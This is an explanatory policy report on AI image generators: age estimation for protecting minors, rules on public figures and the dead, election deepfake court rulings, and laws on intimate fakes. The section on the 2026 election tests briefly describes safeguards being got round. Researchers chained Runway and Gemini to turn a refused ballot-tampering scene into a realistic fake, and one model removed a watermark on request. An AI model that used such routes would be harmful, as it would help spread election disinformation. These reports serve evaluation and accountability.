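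Suppose the errors in estimated age follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, which gives an average error of about 2.4 years. With a cutoff at 18, the software would classify 37% of people aged exactly 17 as adults and 25% of people aged exactly 20 as children. Moving the cutoff to 25 would reduce the share of 17-year-olds classified as adults to 0.4%, but 95% of the 20-year-olds would be classified as children. Very large errors are more common than this curve implies. Several of the best algorithms in the NIST test estimated that about 2% of 17-year-olds were 25 or older.

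Websites commonly use a cutoff for estimated age. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that raising one vendor's cutoff from 25 to 31 reduced the share of minors who passed from 2.9% to 0.3% but increased the share of adults wrongly stopped from 8.2% to 19.9%.

A website can tolerate that because it can ask a customer whose age is in doubt for a passport. An image filter can't do this because the woman in the photograph isn't there and may not know that anyone has uploaded it. When her age is unclear, the filter has to either refuse the request or allow the picture to be made.

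In the NIST results, 30 of the 33 algorithms also misjudged girls aged 14 to 17 as 25 or older more often than boys of the same age. For one of the most accurate, from the company Regula, the rates were 1.2% for girls and 0.3% for boys. NIST would call this error a false positive because the software is meant to detect adults, but in a filter meant to detect children it would be a false negative. If image filters share this tendency, they are more likely to miss girls than boys, and the makers of fake nudes mostly target women and girls.

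Region of birth can matter even more, and a low average error can hide the difference. An Innovatrics algorithm had the lowest average error on mugshots of young adults. Yet on immigration photographs it judged 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa to be 25 or older, compared with 1.4% of those born in East Asia. If software instead underestimates the ages of people in some group, it will miss fewer of their children but refuse more of their adults.

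Picture quality also affects accuracy. The algorithms generally did worse on webcam pictures taken at borders than on office portraits of similar people. Estimates can vary even between pictures of the same person. Rijo describes a NIST test on a decade of daily self-portraits, in which even the most consistent algorithm's estimates had a standard deviation of more than two years. A filter could therefore classify someone as an adult in one picture and as a child in another taken a day later.

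Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that age-estimation algorithms' average errors and the gaps between demographic groups were both falling in May 2026. By then, Innovatrics had reduced its average error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years. Among the new entries, Entrust's algorithm wrongly stopped 6.0% of adult women, the lowest rate so far, and 12.8% of adult men.

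None of this evidence is about OpenAI's classifier, which had a different task, and OpenAI did not break down the classifier's errors by sex or origin. But the evidence suggests that a company should publish such a breakdown before anyone relies on its overall figure. A wholly generated face has no true age, so a test can measure only whether the software agrees with people who looked at the same picture.

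### Children who never used the software

The girls in Almendralejo never used the app that made fake nudes of them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* suggests that sexual pictures are a large part of the publicly recorded harm to children. Of its 1,331 incidents, 316 mainly involved sexualised depictions of minors, and another 131 involved sexual exploitation, such as distributing or selling the images. Together they make up about a third of the total.

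The review's annotators did not record whether the harmed child had used the system. The review can therefore describe children who were harmed without ever using it, but it cannot determine how many there were or show that they account for a third of the incidents. It recommends that future incident reports state whether the harmed child was a user.

The review also argues that controls on misuse would miss most of these cases. Annotators gave each incident one main cause. Of the 447 sexual cases, they attributed only 100 to "malicious use", compared with 138 to a "violation of contextual norms" and 78 to a failure to follow rules or regulations. This is weak evidence because the categories overlap. A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate both violates a norm and acts with malice. Agreement between annotators on causes was also only 0.67, where 1 is perfect, so a different team might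 have classified many of the 138 as malicious use.

The numbers also include only reported cases, taken from public databases that rely mostly on English-language news, court cases and regulators. A girl who finds a fake of herself and tells nobody is not counted, and no incident includes a child's own account.

The review mainly proposes that image services verify the depicted person's consent. This could help with ordinary edits, where a parent might give permission for the birthday photograph. But consent cannot make a sexual picture of a child acceptable, so the service has to recognise that the depicted person is a child and refuse to make one.

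### When the test itself is a crime

A company can lawfully check whether its software recognises children in ordinary photographs. Checking whether a generator will make sexual images of children is much harder, because a test that exposes the flaw also produces an illegal image. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a warning in the House of Lords that testers could be prosecuted for the images they create. The US has no exemption for such testing either.

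Researchers therefore use substitutes. They might test a generator on adult nudity and, separately, on harmless pictures of children, then infer how it would handle the forbidden combination. Mai and colleagues warn that this inference may fail because a model may represent the real material differently from the substitutes. Researchers can also avoid making images at all by feeding random noise through a model with an add-on file attached and using the model's internal activity to judge whether the add-on was built for abuse images. This can help a hosting site screen uploads, but it does not show whether the filters on a general image service work.

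Britain has begun to create a lawful route for testing. In November 2025 the Home Office minister Lord Hanson introduced a "technology testing defence" in amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill. The defence extends to non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography as well as CSAM, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025). The government wanted technology companies and child-safety charities to be able to examine models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

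The defence, in section 111 of the resulting Act, would let the government authorise particular organisations to run these tests. The same Act bans image generators made for producing CSAM, so testers also need permission to possess one. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* confirms that ministers can grant this permission. Testers would have to meet safety conditions, and a government memorandum published by UK Parliament leaves open the possibility of a new offence, punishable by a fine, for serious breaches.

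The testing defence did not yet protect anyone in November 2026. The Act was due to take effect on 29 June, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), but Mai and colleagues report that the government was still implementing the defence. Once it is in force, an authorised organisation could repeat experiments on the real material and find out which substitutes give reliable answers. Researchers without authorisation could then use those substitutes with more confidence. The defence permits tests but does not require companies to run them, and British authorisation would not protect a tester from prosecution in the US.

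## Is the depicted person a public figure?

If the woman on the beach is a real adult, the judgment then depends on how well known she is. People have more freedom to depict her if she is famous, but a fake image of her is also more dangerous.

### Why fame cuts both ways

Voters have good reasons to joke about a head of state and cannot realistically ask her permission first. A user has no comparable reason to make an image of a colleague in a swimsuit. The head of state can also rebut a false image more easily. If one shows her on holiday during a crisis, her office can publish photographs of her at her desk and newspapers will print them, while the colleague has to convince people one at a time.

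A fake is most persuasive when people already know the face or voice. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters received automated calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. An unknown voice would probably have persuaded very few of them. Fakes of famous people are also used to sell things. In October 2023, the actor Tom Hanks warned his followers about an advertisement for a dental plan that used an AI version of him without his permission.

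The purpose of a picture matters as much as the fame of the person in it. A comedian may mock an actor freely, but an advertiser who uses the actor's face without permission violates his right of publicity. Fame also doesn't give anyone extra freedom to make sexual images of a celebrity.

### Satire in American law

American courts worked out who counts as a public figure in libel cases. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a public official who sues over a false statement about official conduct must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court soon extended the rule to public figures who were not officials.

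In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court gave two reasons for protecting private individuals from defamation more than public figures. Public figures usually have better access to the media, so they can correct a falsehood, and most of them chose a prominent role and the scrutiny that comes with it. The Court also recognised that someone who joins a particular controversy can be a public figure for that controversy alone.

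The main case on satire is *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988). Hustler magazine printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. Small print at the bottom labeled it a parody. The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably have taken the advertisement as fact, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public figure cannot win such damages over a caricature unless the caricature contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. The justices refused to make an exception for "outrageous" material because jurors would tend to find opinions they disliked outrageous.

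This reasoning applies only imperfectly to deepfakes. Falwell lost partly because nobody believed the advertisement, but a photorealistic video that its maker considers an obvious joke can look like evidence to someone who sees it without the caption. The actual malice test also fails to distinguish satirists from liars, since both know the event never happened. They differ in whether they expect people to believe it, which a court has to infer from labels, context and how absurd the scene is.

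### Election deepfakes in court

Several states have restricted deceptive deepfakes of candidates, and federal judges have ruled against most of the laws that satirists and campaigners have challenged. The best-known case began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as parody, in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, cited the video when he signed AB 2839 that September, although legislators had introduced the bill months before Kohls made the video, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

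AB 2839 banned altered election content that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record, if it showed a candidate doing or saying something she had not and was likely to harm her reputation or her chances of winning. Anyone who received the content could sue. Satirists could publish deceptive parodies only with a disclaimer. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (August 2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down.

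Judge John Mendez applied strict scrutiny, the usual test for laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work. Mendez accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections, and mentioned the Biden calls, but he found that California had not shown that milder measures would fail. It could have banned only lies about when, where and how to vote, allowed only candidates who were actually harmed to sue, or paid for public education. The law was also lopsided because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one.

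California argued that true satire was safe because it does not pretend to be an authentic record. But the state had earlier told the court that a voter could have believed the Harris video, and Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' jokes for real. Any rule based on what a reasonable viewer believes would have this problem, because some good satire looks real for the first few seconds. The disclaimer did not solve it, since it would have filled the whole screen in many videos, and Mendez wrote that requiring one "would kill the joke".

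The same month, Mendez struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). California appealed, and the plaintiffs filed their answer in March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page that their lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute started in 2024.

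A judge in Hawaii reached a similar result on 30 January 2026. Hawaii's law applied only to material that supported or opposed a candidate or ballot question, and it carried criminal penalties. One plaintiff, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post AI-generated pictures of Governor Josh Green holding signs, according to the US District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). One sign was to read "Satire and parody require labels". If the picture counted as deceptive, she would have had to add a label in letters at least as large as those on the sign.

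The Hawaiian ruling deals more fully with the strongest argument for such laws, that corrections come too late. The state's expert testified that political deepfakes are realistic, memorable and quick to spread. The challengers' expert replied that the same is true of written falsehoods. Both experts agreed that teaching people about digital media would help, though the state's expert said it would cost more than a ban. *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes the court's answer that a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency".

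This may well be right as constitutional law, but the courts seem too confident in corrections, since people can go on relying on a deepfake they know is fake, as Flynn and colleagues note. Mendez pointed to X's Community Notes and Grok as fact-checking tools that already work at scale. Yet when researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, showed fake election material to popular chatbots in 2026, most failed to recognise it. Some failed on images they had generated, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*.

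Two other states have had more limited rulings. In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters stopped Montana from enforcing its AI campaign advertising law against former legislator Dan Bartel and a political committee he works with (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*). Her order allowed the committee to run its advertisements in that autumn's state legislative races but did not cover other advertisers.

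Minnesota makes it a crime to share a deepfake shortly before an election if the person knows it is fake and means to hurt a candidate or influence the result, as MediaPost explains in *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. A legislator asked the courts to suspend the law, but in February 2026 a federal appeals court refused because she had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The decision kept the law in force but leaves open whether it is constitutional.

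### Asking the state for permission

The United Arab Emirates presumes the opposite. In September 2025 its Media Council announced that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without official approval breaks the country's media rules and can lead to a fine. The council presented this as a defence against misinformation and attacks on people's dignity.

A rule like this is easy to apply because a moderator only has to check whether the user has a permit, not judge whether a picture is funny or whether a reasonable viewer would believe it. It would also stop the fake Biden calls and the Hanks advertisement. But the official who grants the permit may work for the person in the picture, whereas California's law left the final decision to a judge. A satirist is also unlikely to get a permit for a joke about the government.

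The First Amendment restrains only the government, so an American company may refuse to make a picture that no state could ban. The rulings on election deepfakes therefore leave much of the decision with company policy staff.

### Block, opt-out, opt-in

OpenAI has tried three different rules in products that overlapped in time. Its DALL·E image generators had filters meant to block any picture of a public figure. A blanket ban like this blocks fakes of a senator, but it also blocks cartoons of her and a teacher's illustration for a lesson about her.

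In March 2025 OpenAI began letting GPT-4o depict adult public figures unless they opted out. It expected this to benefit education, history, satire and political speech. It kept its usual bans on sexual, hateful and illegal material and its safeguards for uploaded photographs of real people.

Six months later, OpenAI chose an opt-in policy for video. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a generator that refused to make videos of public figures from text. It also blocked videos of any other real person, except users who had agreed through a feature called cameo, which lets someone register their likeness for use in their own videos and, if they allow it, in other users' videos. OpenAI also restricted uploads of photorealistic pictures of people, which removed the easiest way to depict a private individual.

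The company said its rule is stricter for video because very realistic video and sound raise greater concerns about misuse and deception. That is plausible, because a video, unlike a still picture, can show a politician saying something they never said. But the difference is one of degree, since a still of a senator accepting an envelope of cash could also do a lot of harm. Separate rules for realistic pictures and cartoons would be easier to justify than separate rules for videos and stills.

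The three rules also need different software. To block every public figure, a company needs a full gallery of famous faces. In the earlier example, a gallery of 10,000 people wrongly blocked about one invented face in 100. Under opt-out, the gallery needs only the people who objected. If 500 did, the filter would wrongly block about one invented face in 2,000. Opt-in requires a single reliable comparison for each person who registers, but the company must still block images of everyone else.

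### Who is "important enough"?

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, defended the opt-out rule when the company introduced it. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025), she argues that AI lab employees should not decide what other people may create. She considers public figures a tricky case because news, satire and the interests of the depicted person conflict. OpenAI wanted to treat people equally whatever their status, so it declined to judge who was "important enough" to protect and let anyone its models could depict decide whether to opt out.

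Jang also argues more broadly against caution. A company that bans a kind of picture hears about the harm it prevents but never about the jokes, lessons and ideas that people would have produced, so she thinks companies tend to underrate small everyday benefits. She considers it a mistake to require each benefit to outweigh the worst imaginable misuse.

This is a good argument against banning all public figures, but a weaker one for opt-out, which puts the work on the depicted person. She has to learn that the product exists, find and complete the form, and then do the same for every other company with a similar rule. A film star has an agent for this, but a retired newsreader may not find out that she can object until someone sends her a picture. Until then, the company treats her silence as permission, which Kirkpatrick would say it had no right to do.

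Opt-out also gives powerful people a veto. A prime minister who dislikes caricatures can fill in the form to stop anyone from using that product to make one of her, even a fair one. Falwell wanted roughly this power over Hustler, and the Supreme Court refused it. OpenAI could turn down requests from heads of government, but its staff would then still be deciding who is important.

OpenAI probably didn't avoid deciding who is a public figure. The list was for people whom the models could depict, and a model can depict someone from her name only if its training data contained enough pictures of her. That is a rough measure of fame, though a strange one, since it favours people who are often photographed over people who hold power. OpenAI's block on famous minors also required some way to tell which children were famous.

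For still pictures, opt-out seems a reasonable default for people who hold or seek power, as long as the company doesn't let them veto obvious satire. It is harder to defend for people who are merely well known, because the public has less reason to depict them and many of them have no staff to watch for new products.

### A protest with fifteen famous people

Written policies don't reveal how generators behave, so the Tow Center, a research centre at Columbia Journalism School, tested six of them in 2025. It asked each to show 15 politicians, technology executives and other well-known people at a protest. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes the results for five:

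| System | Rule or practice for adult public figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | Opt-in | Depicted nobody without a cameo |
| ChatGPT | Opt-out | Depicted about half of the 15 |
| Gemini | Recently loosened | Depicted Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Taylor Swift, among others |
| Meta AI | Few restrictions | Refused only Swift |
| Grok | Few restrictions | Refused nobody |

The figure for ChatGPT is surprisingly low, since a rule that allows every adult who has not objected should let it depict nearly all of them. Several may have opted out, or another filter may have reacted to the combination of a politician and a protest. CJR does not explain it. Sora's result depends on the testers having made straightforward requests. The detection company Reality Defender used more sophisticated methods and made deepfakes with Sora within a day of its release.

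The test involved only one fairly harmless kind of scene. A system that will show a senator at a protest may still refuse to show her taking a bribe. But the results show how much the companies disagreed in the same month about the same 15 people. A year earlier, neither Google nor OpenAI had allowed such pictures.

Most of the companies' written rules now concern what the user does with the likeness. Google's policy on prohibited uses, as revised in December 2024, forbids impersonating a living or dead person to deceive, which leaves room for open parody. xAI's January 2025 acceptable use policy forbids pornographic depictions of real people and violations of their right of publicity. A year later, X banned editing real people into revealing clothing. Meta labels AI-generated material that it detects on its platforms.

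Midjourney, an independent image company, has been stricter about politics. It blocked pictures of Biden and Trump during the 2024 campaign, and its terms forbade users from making images for political campaigns.

Rules about deception are fairer than rules about fame, but they are much harder for an image generator to enforce. When a user asks for a picture of a senator at a protest, the request doesn't show whether the user will post it as a joke or as news.

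Politicians have made such pictures seem normal. Andrew Cuomo, running for mayor of New York in 2025, published an advertisement in which an AI-generated version of him drove a subway train and washed the windows of a skyscraper. Newsom, who had signed California's laws against deepfakes, was posting AI-generated videos that mocked Vice President JD Vance. Cuomo could consent to pictures of himself. Vance presumably did not consent to the videos of him, but any satirist could also have made them without asking him.

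### Fake election pictures in 2026

The Brennan Center tested six image generators in the spring of 2026 and again in October, shortly before the US midterm elections. Its researchers asked for deceptive pictures and documents, including a picture of someone stuffing a pile of ballots into a drop box, a picture of a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive, and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. In the spring, all six generators produced convincing fakes.

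Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that only OpenAI had clearly improved by October. Ahmed writes that ChatGPT now consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons, whereas in the spring it had occasionally made realistic fakes. It had also become more consistent across versions. In the spring, one version refused to remove a "fictional" watermark from a fake memo, while a faster version removed it on request. In October, the faster version drew the memo as a cartoon and the slower one refused.

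According to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), two generators got worse and the others changed little. Google's Gemini made more realistic pictures than before and dropped its visible watermark, though it kept an invisible one. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting, with some garbled text, after refusing to make it in April.

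Some apparent refusals were easy to undo. When the researchers asked the generator Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary letters instead of ballots. Because each company controlled only its own step, the researchers were able to upload that picture to Gemini and have it replace the letters with ballots.

Cartoons are a sensible compromise for public figures as well. A cartoon of a senator stuffing a ballot box still makes the satirist's point, and hardly anyone will mistake it for a photograph. Satirists lose something, since Kohls's parody worked because the voice sounded like Harris, but they lose much less than they would under a ban.

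However, the prompts Ahmed describes were for scenes and documents and did not name politicians. The test is therefore better evidence about election lies in general than about fakes of candidates. A separate test suggests that candidates had less protection. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported in late October that OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures conveying false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The findings may differ because the tests used different versions of the product, or because a filter tuned to recognise ballots and official memos is worse at detecting fakes of a candidate in an embarrassing situation. Neither test measured how many voters saw such pictures or changed their minds because of them.

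### Local candidates

A first-time candidate for a state legislature counts as a public figure in American libel law, just as a president does. She chose to run, and voters need to be free to criticise her. But she has little of the media access that the Supreme Court, in *Gertz*, assumed public figures have. If a fake image of her appears three days before the vote, there may be no local newspaper to correct it, and most voters know too little about her to notice that it is out of character.

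Image generators are also less likely to produce an accurate likeness of a lesser-known politician. In the Tow Center's test, both Grok and Meta AI failed to depict Zohran Mamdani accurately, although he was a leading candidate for mayor of the largest US city. A user who types only the name of a candidate for a rural seat is even less likely to get an accurate image of her. But her opponents can upload the portrait from her campaign website, and a filter that recognises only celebrities will not identify her.

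An election authority could help image companies recognize candidates. It already has a list of them and could invite each one to supply a photograph, which the companies would use until the election was over. They would only have to check images against a few thousand faces, which is a small number. The companies could then restrict realistic pictures of these candidates and still allow cartoons. They would have to adopt this scheme voluntarily, because a state that required it would probably face the objections that defeated California's law.

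### People who are famous for a week

Suppose a bystander films the woman on the beach shouting at a lifeguard, and 50 million people watch the clip. For a few days she is better known than most senators. Users will want to put her into other scenes, and most of the results will be jokes.

She has a good claim to be a private individual under *Gertz*, because she did not seek attention and has no press office. In a similar case, *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), a scientist sued a senator who had mocked his publicly funded research on monkeys. The Supreme Court held that the scientist was not a public figure, and that people accused of defamation cannot create their own defence by making their target famous. By the same reasoning, the users who spread the clip can't use her notoriety to justify what they make next.

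A newspaper may report the argument, and a cartoonist may draw it, because both are commenting on something she did. A realistic fake video of her hitting the lifeguard is a false accusation, and she would have trouble rebutting it because people have already seen her lose her temper.

Lists and training data are updated too slowly to cover a woman who is briefly famous for one clip. She will probably be forgotten before an opt-out request takes effect. A generator trained before the clip appeared can't draw her from her name, so users will have to upload a frame from the clip. A rule about uploads can therefore protect her without anyone deciding how famous she is. But companies may train their next models on thousands of copies of the clip, and those models might be able to draw her from her name a year later, when she is a private individual again.

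### The dead

Sora's opt-in rule had a gap, because a dead person can't register a cameo. At launch OpenAI let users make videos of historical figures, and within days they had made many of Martin Luther King Jr. Some showed him making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. His daughter Bernice King publicly asked people to stop. So did Zelda Williams, whose father, the actor Robin Williams, was also a popular subject.

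In mid-October 2025 OpenAI suspended videos of King at the request of his estate. The company said there were strong free-speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness. It allowed representatives of other dead people to request the same treatment. In effect, living people had to opt in before they could be depicted, while dead people could be depicted unless their representatives opted out.

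American law protects the dead unevenly. A family normally can't sue for libel on behalf of a dead relative, but in some states the right of publicity can continue after death. In California it lasts for 70 years. A 2024 California law extended this protection to digital replicas in films and recordings, with exceptions for satire, criticism, scholarship and documentaries.

The case for allowing such videos is that King belongs to American history as well as to his family. A teacher might want to show a class what a march looked like from the front row, and a satirist might have King comment on politicians who quote him selectively. Heirs can have interests of their own. King's estate has long charged for the use of his famous speech, and sued CBS after the network used parts of it in a documentary. If estates decide who may depict the dead, they will approve flattering videos more readily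 than honest ones.

However, a dead person like King can't deny saying something, so viewers depend on archives that most of them will never consult. Besides misinforming viewers, the monkey videos used his face to repeat a racist insult, which hurt his children and many people who had never met him. A rule against racist abuse would have covered those videos without banning the classroom march.

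It is harder to say whether the family should also be able to stop the march. Their grief is a strong reason to let them if the person died last year, but that reason weakens with time and is weak for someone who died in 1865. A fixed period of control after death, with exceptions like California's, would reflect this better than an opt-out with no end date. Once the period ended, a company would also no longer have to decide which of several quarrelling relatives speaks for the dead person.

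## Private individuals and the question of consent

Suppose the woman on the beach is a 30-year-old accountant who holds no office and has never been famous. Voters have no need to joke about her, so little weighs against her wishes. If the picture is intimate, the main question is whether she agreed to it.

### A fact that leaves no trace in the image

Consent depends on what the person depicted has agreed to, and it can change while the picture stays the same. A woman may let her husband take a nude picture of her but not post it. If he posts it after they separate, he does so without her consent, even though the file is identical to the one she approved.

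*Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. More than 14% reported that someone had made, shared or threatened to share an altered image showing them nude or in a sexual way, and about 8% admitted doing this to someone else. The true share of targets may be higher, since people can't report images they don't know about. Lawmakers were slow to act partly because the images are fake. Until 2023, the law on intimate images in England and Wales excluded deepfakes on those grounds.

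### Publishing a fake in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate fake of an adult online. Prosecutors have to prove all of the following beyond reasonable doubt:

- The defendant knowingly published a realistic fake of an identifiable adult.
- She did not consent to its publication.
- She had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting.
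- What it shows is not a matter of public concern.
- The defendant meant to harm her by publishing it, or its publication did harm her, whether psychologically, financially or in her reputation.

The U.S. Congress defined consent as "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", free from force, fraud and coercion, so silence is not enough. Agreeing to the making of an image, or sending it to one person, does not count as agreeing to its publication. The husband in the example therefore can't defend himself by saying that his wife helped him make the picture. If it were a genuine photograph, prosecutors would instead have to prove that he knew, or should have known, that she could reasonably expect privacy when he took or obtained it.

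The voluntary exposure element suits real photographs better than fakes, because nobody can expose a scene that never took place. A defendant might still argue that a woman who has modelled nude for money has already exposed what the fake shows. If a court accepted that argument, the law would least protect people whose work makes them obvious targets.

"Public concern" appears to come from free-speech law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The Supreme Court has used the phrase for speech about any "political, social, or other concern to the community" and for subjects of legitimate news interest. A genuine photograph of a mayor exposing himself in his office might qualify, but a fabricated one is much less likely to, since it records nothing the public could have an interest in knowing. Congress also tied the condition to what the image shows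 rather than to the fame of the person in it, so a fake nude of a senator isn't lawful merely because she is a senator. The condition will rarely matter for the accountant.

The offence is different if the depicted person is under 18. Prosecutors don't have to prove harm, a lack of consent or the absence of public concern, but they must prove that the defendant published the image to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum sentence is three years instead of two. These offences exclude images that meet the federal definition of child pornography, which other federal statutes already cover, so the offence involving minors mainly adds protection against nude images that don't meet that definition.

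The Act does not cover making or keeping a fake. It covers threats to publish one only if the person making the threat intends to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause distress, and the maximum sentence is 18 months in prison when the fake depicts an adult. The Act also doesn't define "publish". The Congressional Research Service thinks a court could decide that sending a fake to one person by direct message is not publishing, although one federal court has treated Twitter direct messages as publishing under another part of the same statute. If a court finds the word ambiguous, it may have to give the defendant the benefit of the doubt. A man who sends a fake of the accountant to each of her colleagues separately might therefore argue that he did not publish it.

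NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, points out that the Act also does not expressly allow her to sue him. A 2022 federal law lets people sue over genuine intimate images, but courts have not settled whether it covers fakes.

### Making one in England and Wales

The English creation offence has far fewer elements. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a person commits it by intentionally creating an intimate fake of another adult without that adult's consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. Prosecutors don't have to show that the creator intended or caused harm, or that anyone else saw the picture.

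To decide whether a man's belief that a woman consented was reasonable, a court looks at all the circumstances, including anything he did to find out. This makes it hard for him to rely on a guess that she wouldn't have minded. Consent can be general, so a couple who have agreed to make such pictures together don't have to agree again for each one.

The offence carries up to six months in prison under current sentencing rules. Prosecutors normally have six months from the act to bring a charge for this kind of offence in a magistrates' court, which would be too short for someone who finds a fake a year later. Parliament therefore allowed up to three years, as long as prosecutors bring the charge within six months of having enough evidence.

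Editing a genuine nude does not count as creating a fake if the edit reveals nothing intimate that the original didn't show and adds nobody to the picture. Without this exception, a man who brightened a nude photograph his girlfriend sent him might have committed a crime. A defendant can also avoid conviction by proving he had a "reasonable excuse". Parliament did not define the term, but it required ministers to publish, within two years, a review of how the defence works.

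Sharing intimate images is an older offence, in force since 31 January 2024, and it covers deepfakes, according to the College of Policing's *Sharing photographs or film of people in an intimate state*. Under the statute, *Sharing or threatening to share intimate photograph or film*, the penalty depends on motive. Sharing without consent or a reasonable belief in consent carries up to six months in prison. The maximum rises to two years if the sharer wants to alarm, distress or humiliate the person depicted, or wants sexual gratification for themselves or someone else. Believing that the person consented is no defence if the sharer intended to humiliate them.

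Threatening to share an image is also a crime, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the image exists. This matters more now that anyone can make a convincing fake in seconds, because a blackmailer no longer needs to have a picture for his victim to believe him.

A man who posts a fake nude of the accountant in the office chat as a joke has already committed the English offence. In the United States, prosecutors would have to show that the picture harmed her. They usually could once she had seen it, but they would need her evidence.

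### Banning the tools

These offences apply to individual users, who are numerous and often anonymous. Lawmakers have therefore also gone after the companies that supply the software.

In England and Wales, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it a crime, from 29 June 2026, to make or supply something "for use as a generator" of intimate fakes. The maximum sentence is three years, and directors who connive in the offence commit it too. The court asks whether a reasonable person would consider that the defendant supplied the thing for that use. An app sold to undress women is clearly covered, while a general image generator that some customers misuse is harder to classify. A supplier has a defence if it took "all reasonable steps" to stop people from making intimate fakes without the depicted person's consent, so a tool for consenting adults can be lawful.

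Consent makes no difference under the Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology* (HF 1606). The law forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service, whatever its purpose, from letting users "nudify" a picture. Nudifying means producing an image that appears to expose an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it was theirs. The depicted person can sue for up to three times their actual losses plus punitive damages, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

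Three women testified for Minnesota's bill to ban AI nudification after a man they knew and trusted had nudified images of them. One said that he had taken a family photograph from her private Facebook account and had made fakes of more than 80 other women. Careful privacy settings would not have protected her, because he was among the people she had allowed to see her account. The bill passed by 197 votes to 1, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

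The law exempts services that require a user's "technical skill", which it defines as a substantial application of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment. Ordinary photo-editing software should therefore remain legal. The exemption resembles Kirkpatrick's line between the painter and the deepfake user and is open to the same objection. The state has a practical reason for drawing the line there, though. One of the women testified that a 12-year-old could make such an image of a classmate "in the time it takes to walk between classes", whereas few 12-year-olds could make one by hand.

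Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. xAI argued that the law restricts protected expression, holds providers responsible for what users make even when safeguards are in place, and covers some consensual pictures. The state attorney general's office replied in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the ban regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone expresses. It drew on an earlier court ruling that selling tools for breaking digital locks is no more expressive than selling lock picks.

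The comparison with a lock pick is not quite right, because a lock pick is the same object whatever is behind the door, whereas nobody can tell whether software has nudified a picture without looking at what the picture shows. xAI also seems to be right about consensual pictures, since the text contains no exception for them. The text also lacks the English Act's defence for a company that took all reasonable steps. If users make 10,000 attempts and a filter stops 99% of them, the maximum penalty for the 100 that get through is $50 million. A court might decide that a company with a good filter has not "allowed" those 100, but the company's case would depend on how the court read that word.

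A federal judge refused to block the law on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited so long to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold on 2 October while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Neither decision was a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional.

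The table compares what the three regimes cover when an intimate fake depicts an adult. Its entries for federal law draw on the Act and on Mai and colleagues.

| Act | US federal law | England and Wales | Minnesota's tool ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating | No | Yes | Only when a service does it for a user |
| Possessing | No | Not under these offences | No |
| Sharing | Yes, if it counts as publishing | Yes | No |
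| Supplying a tool | No | Yes | Yes, but on hold |

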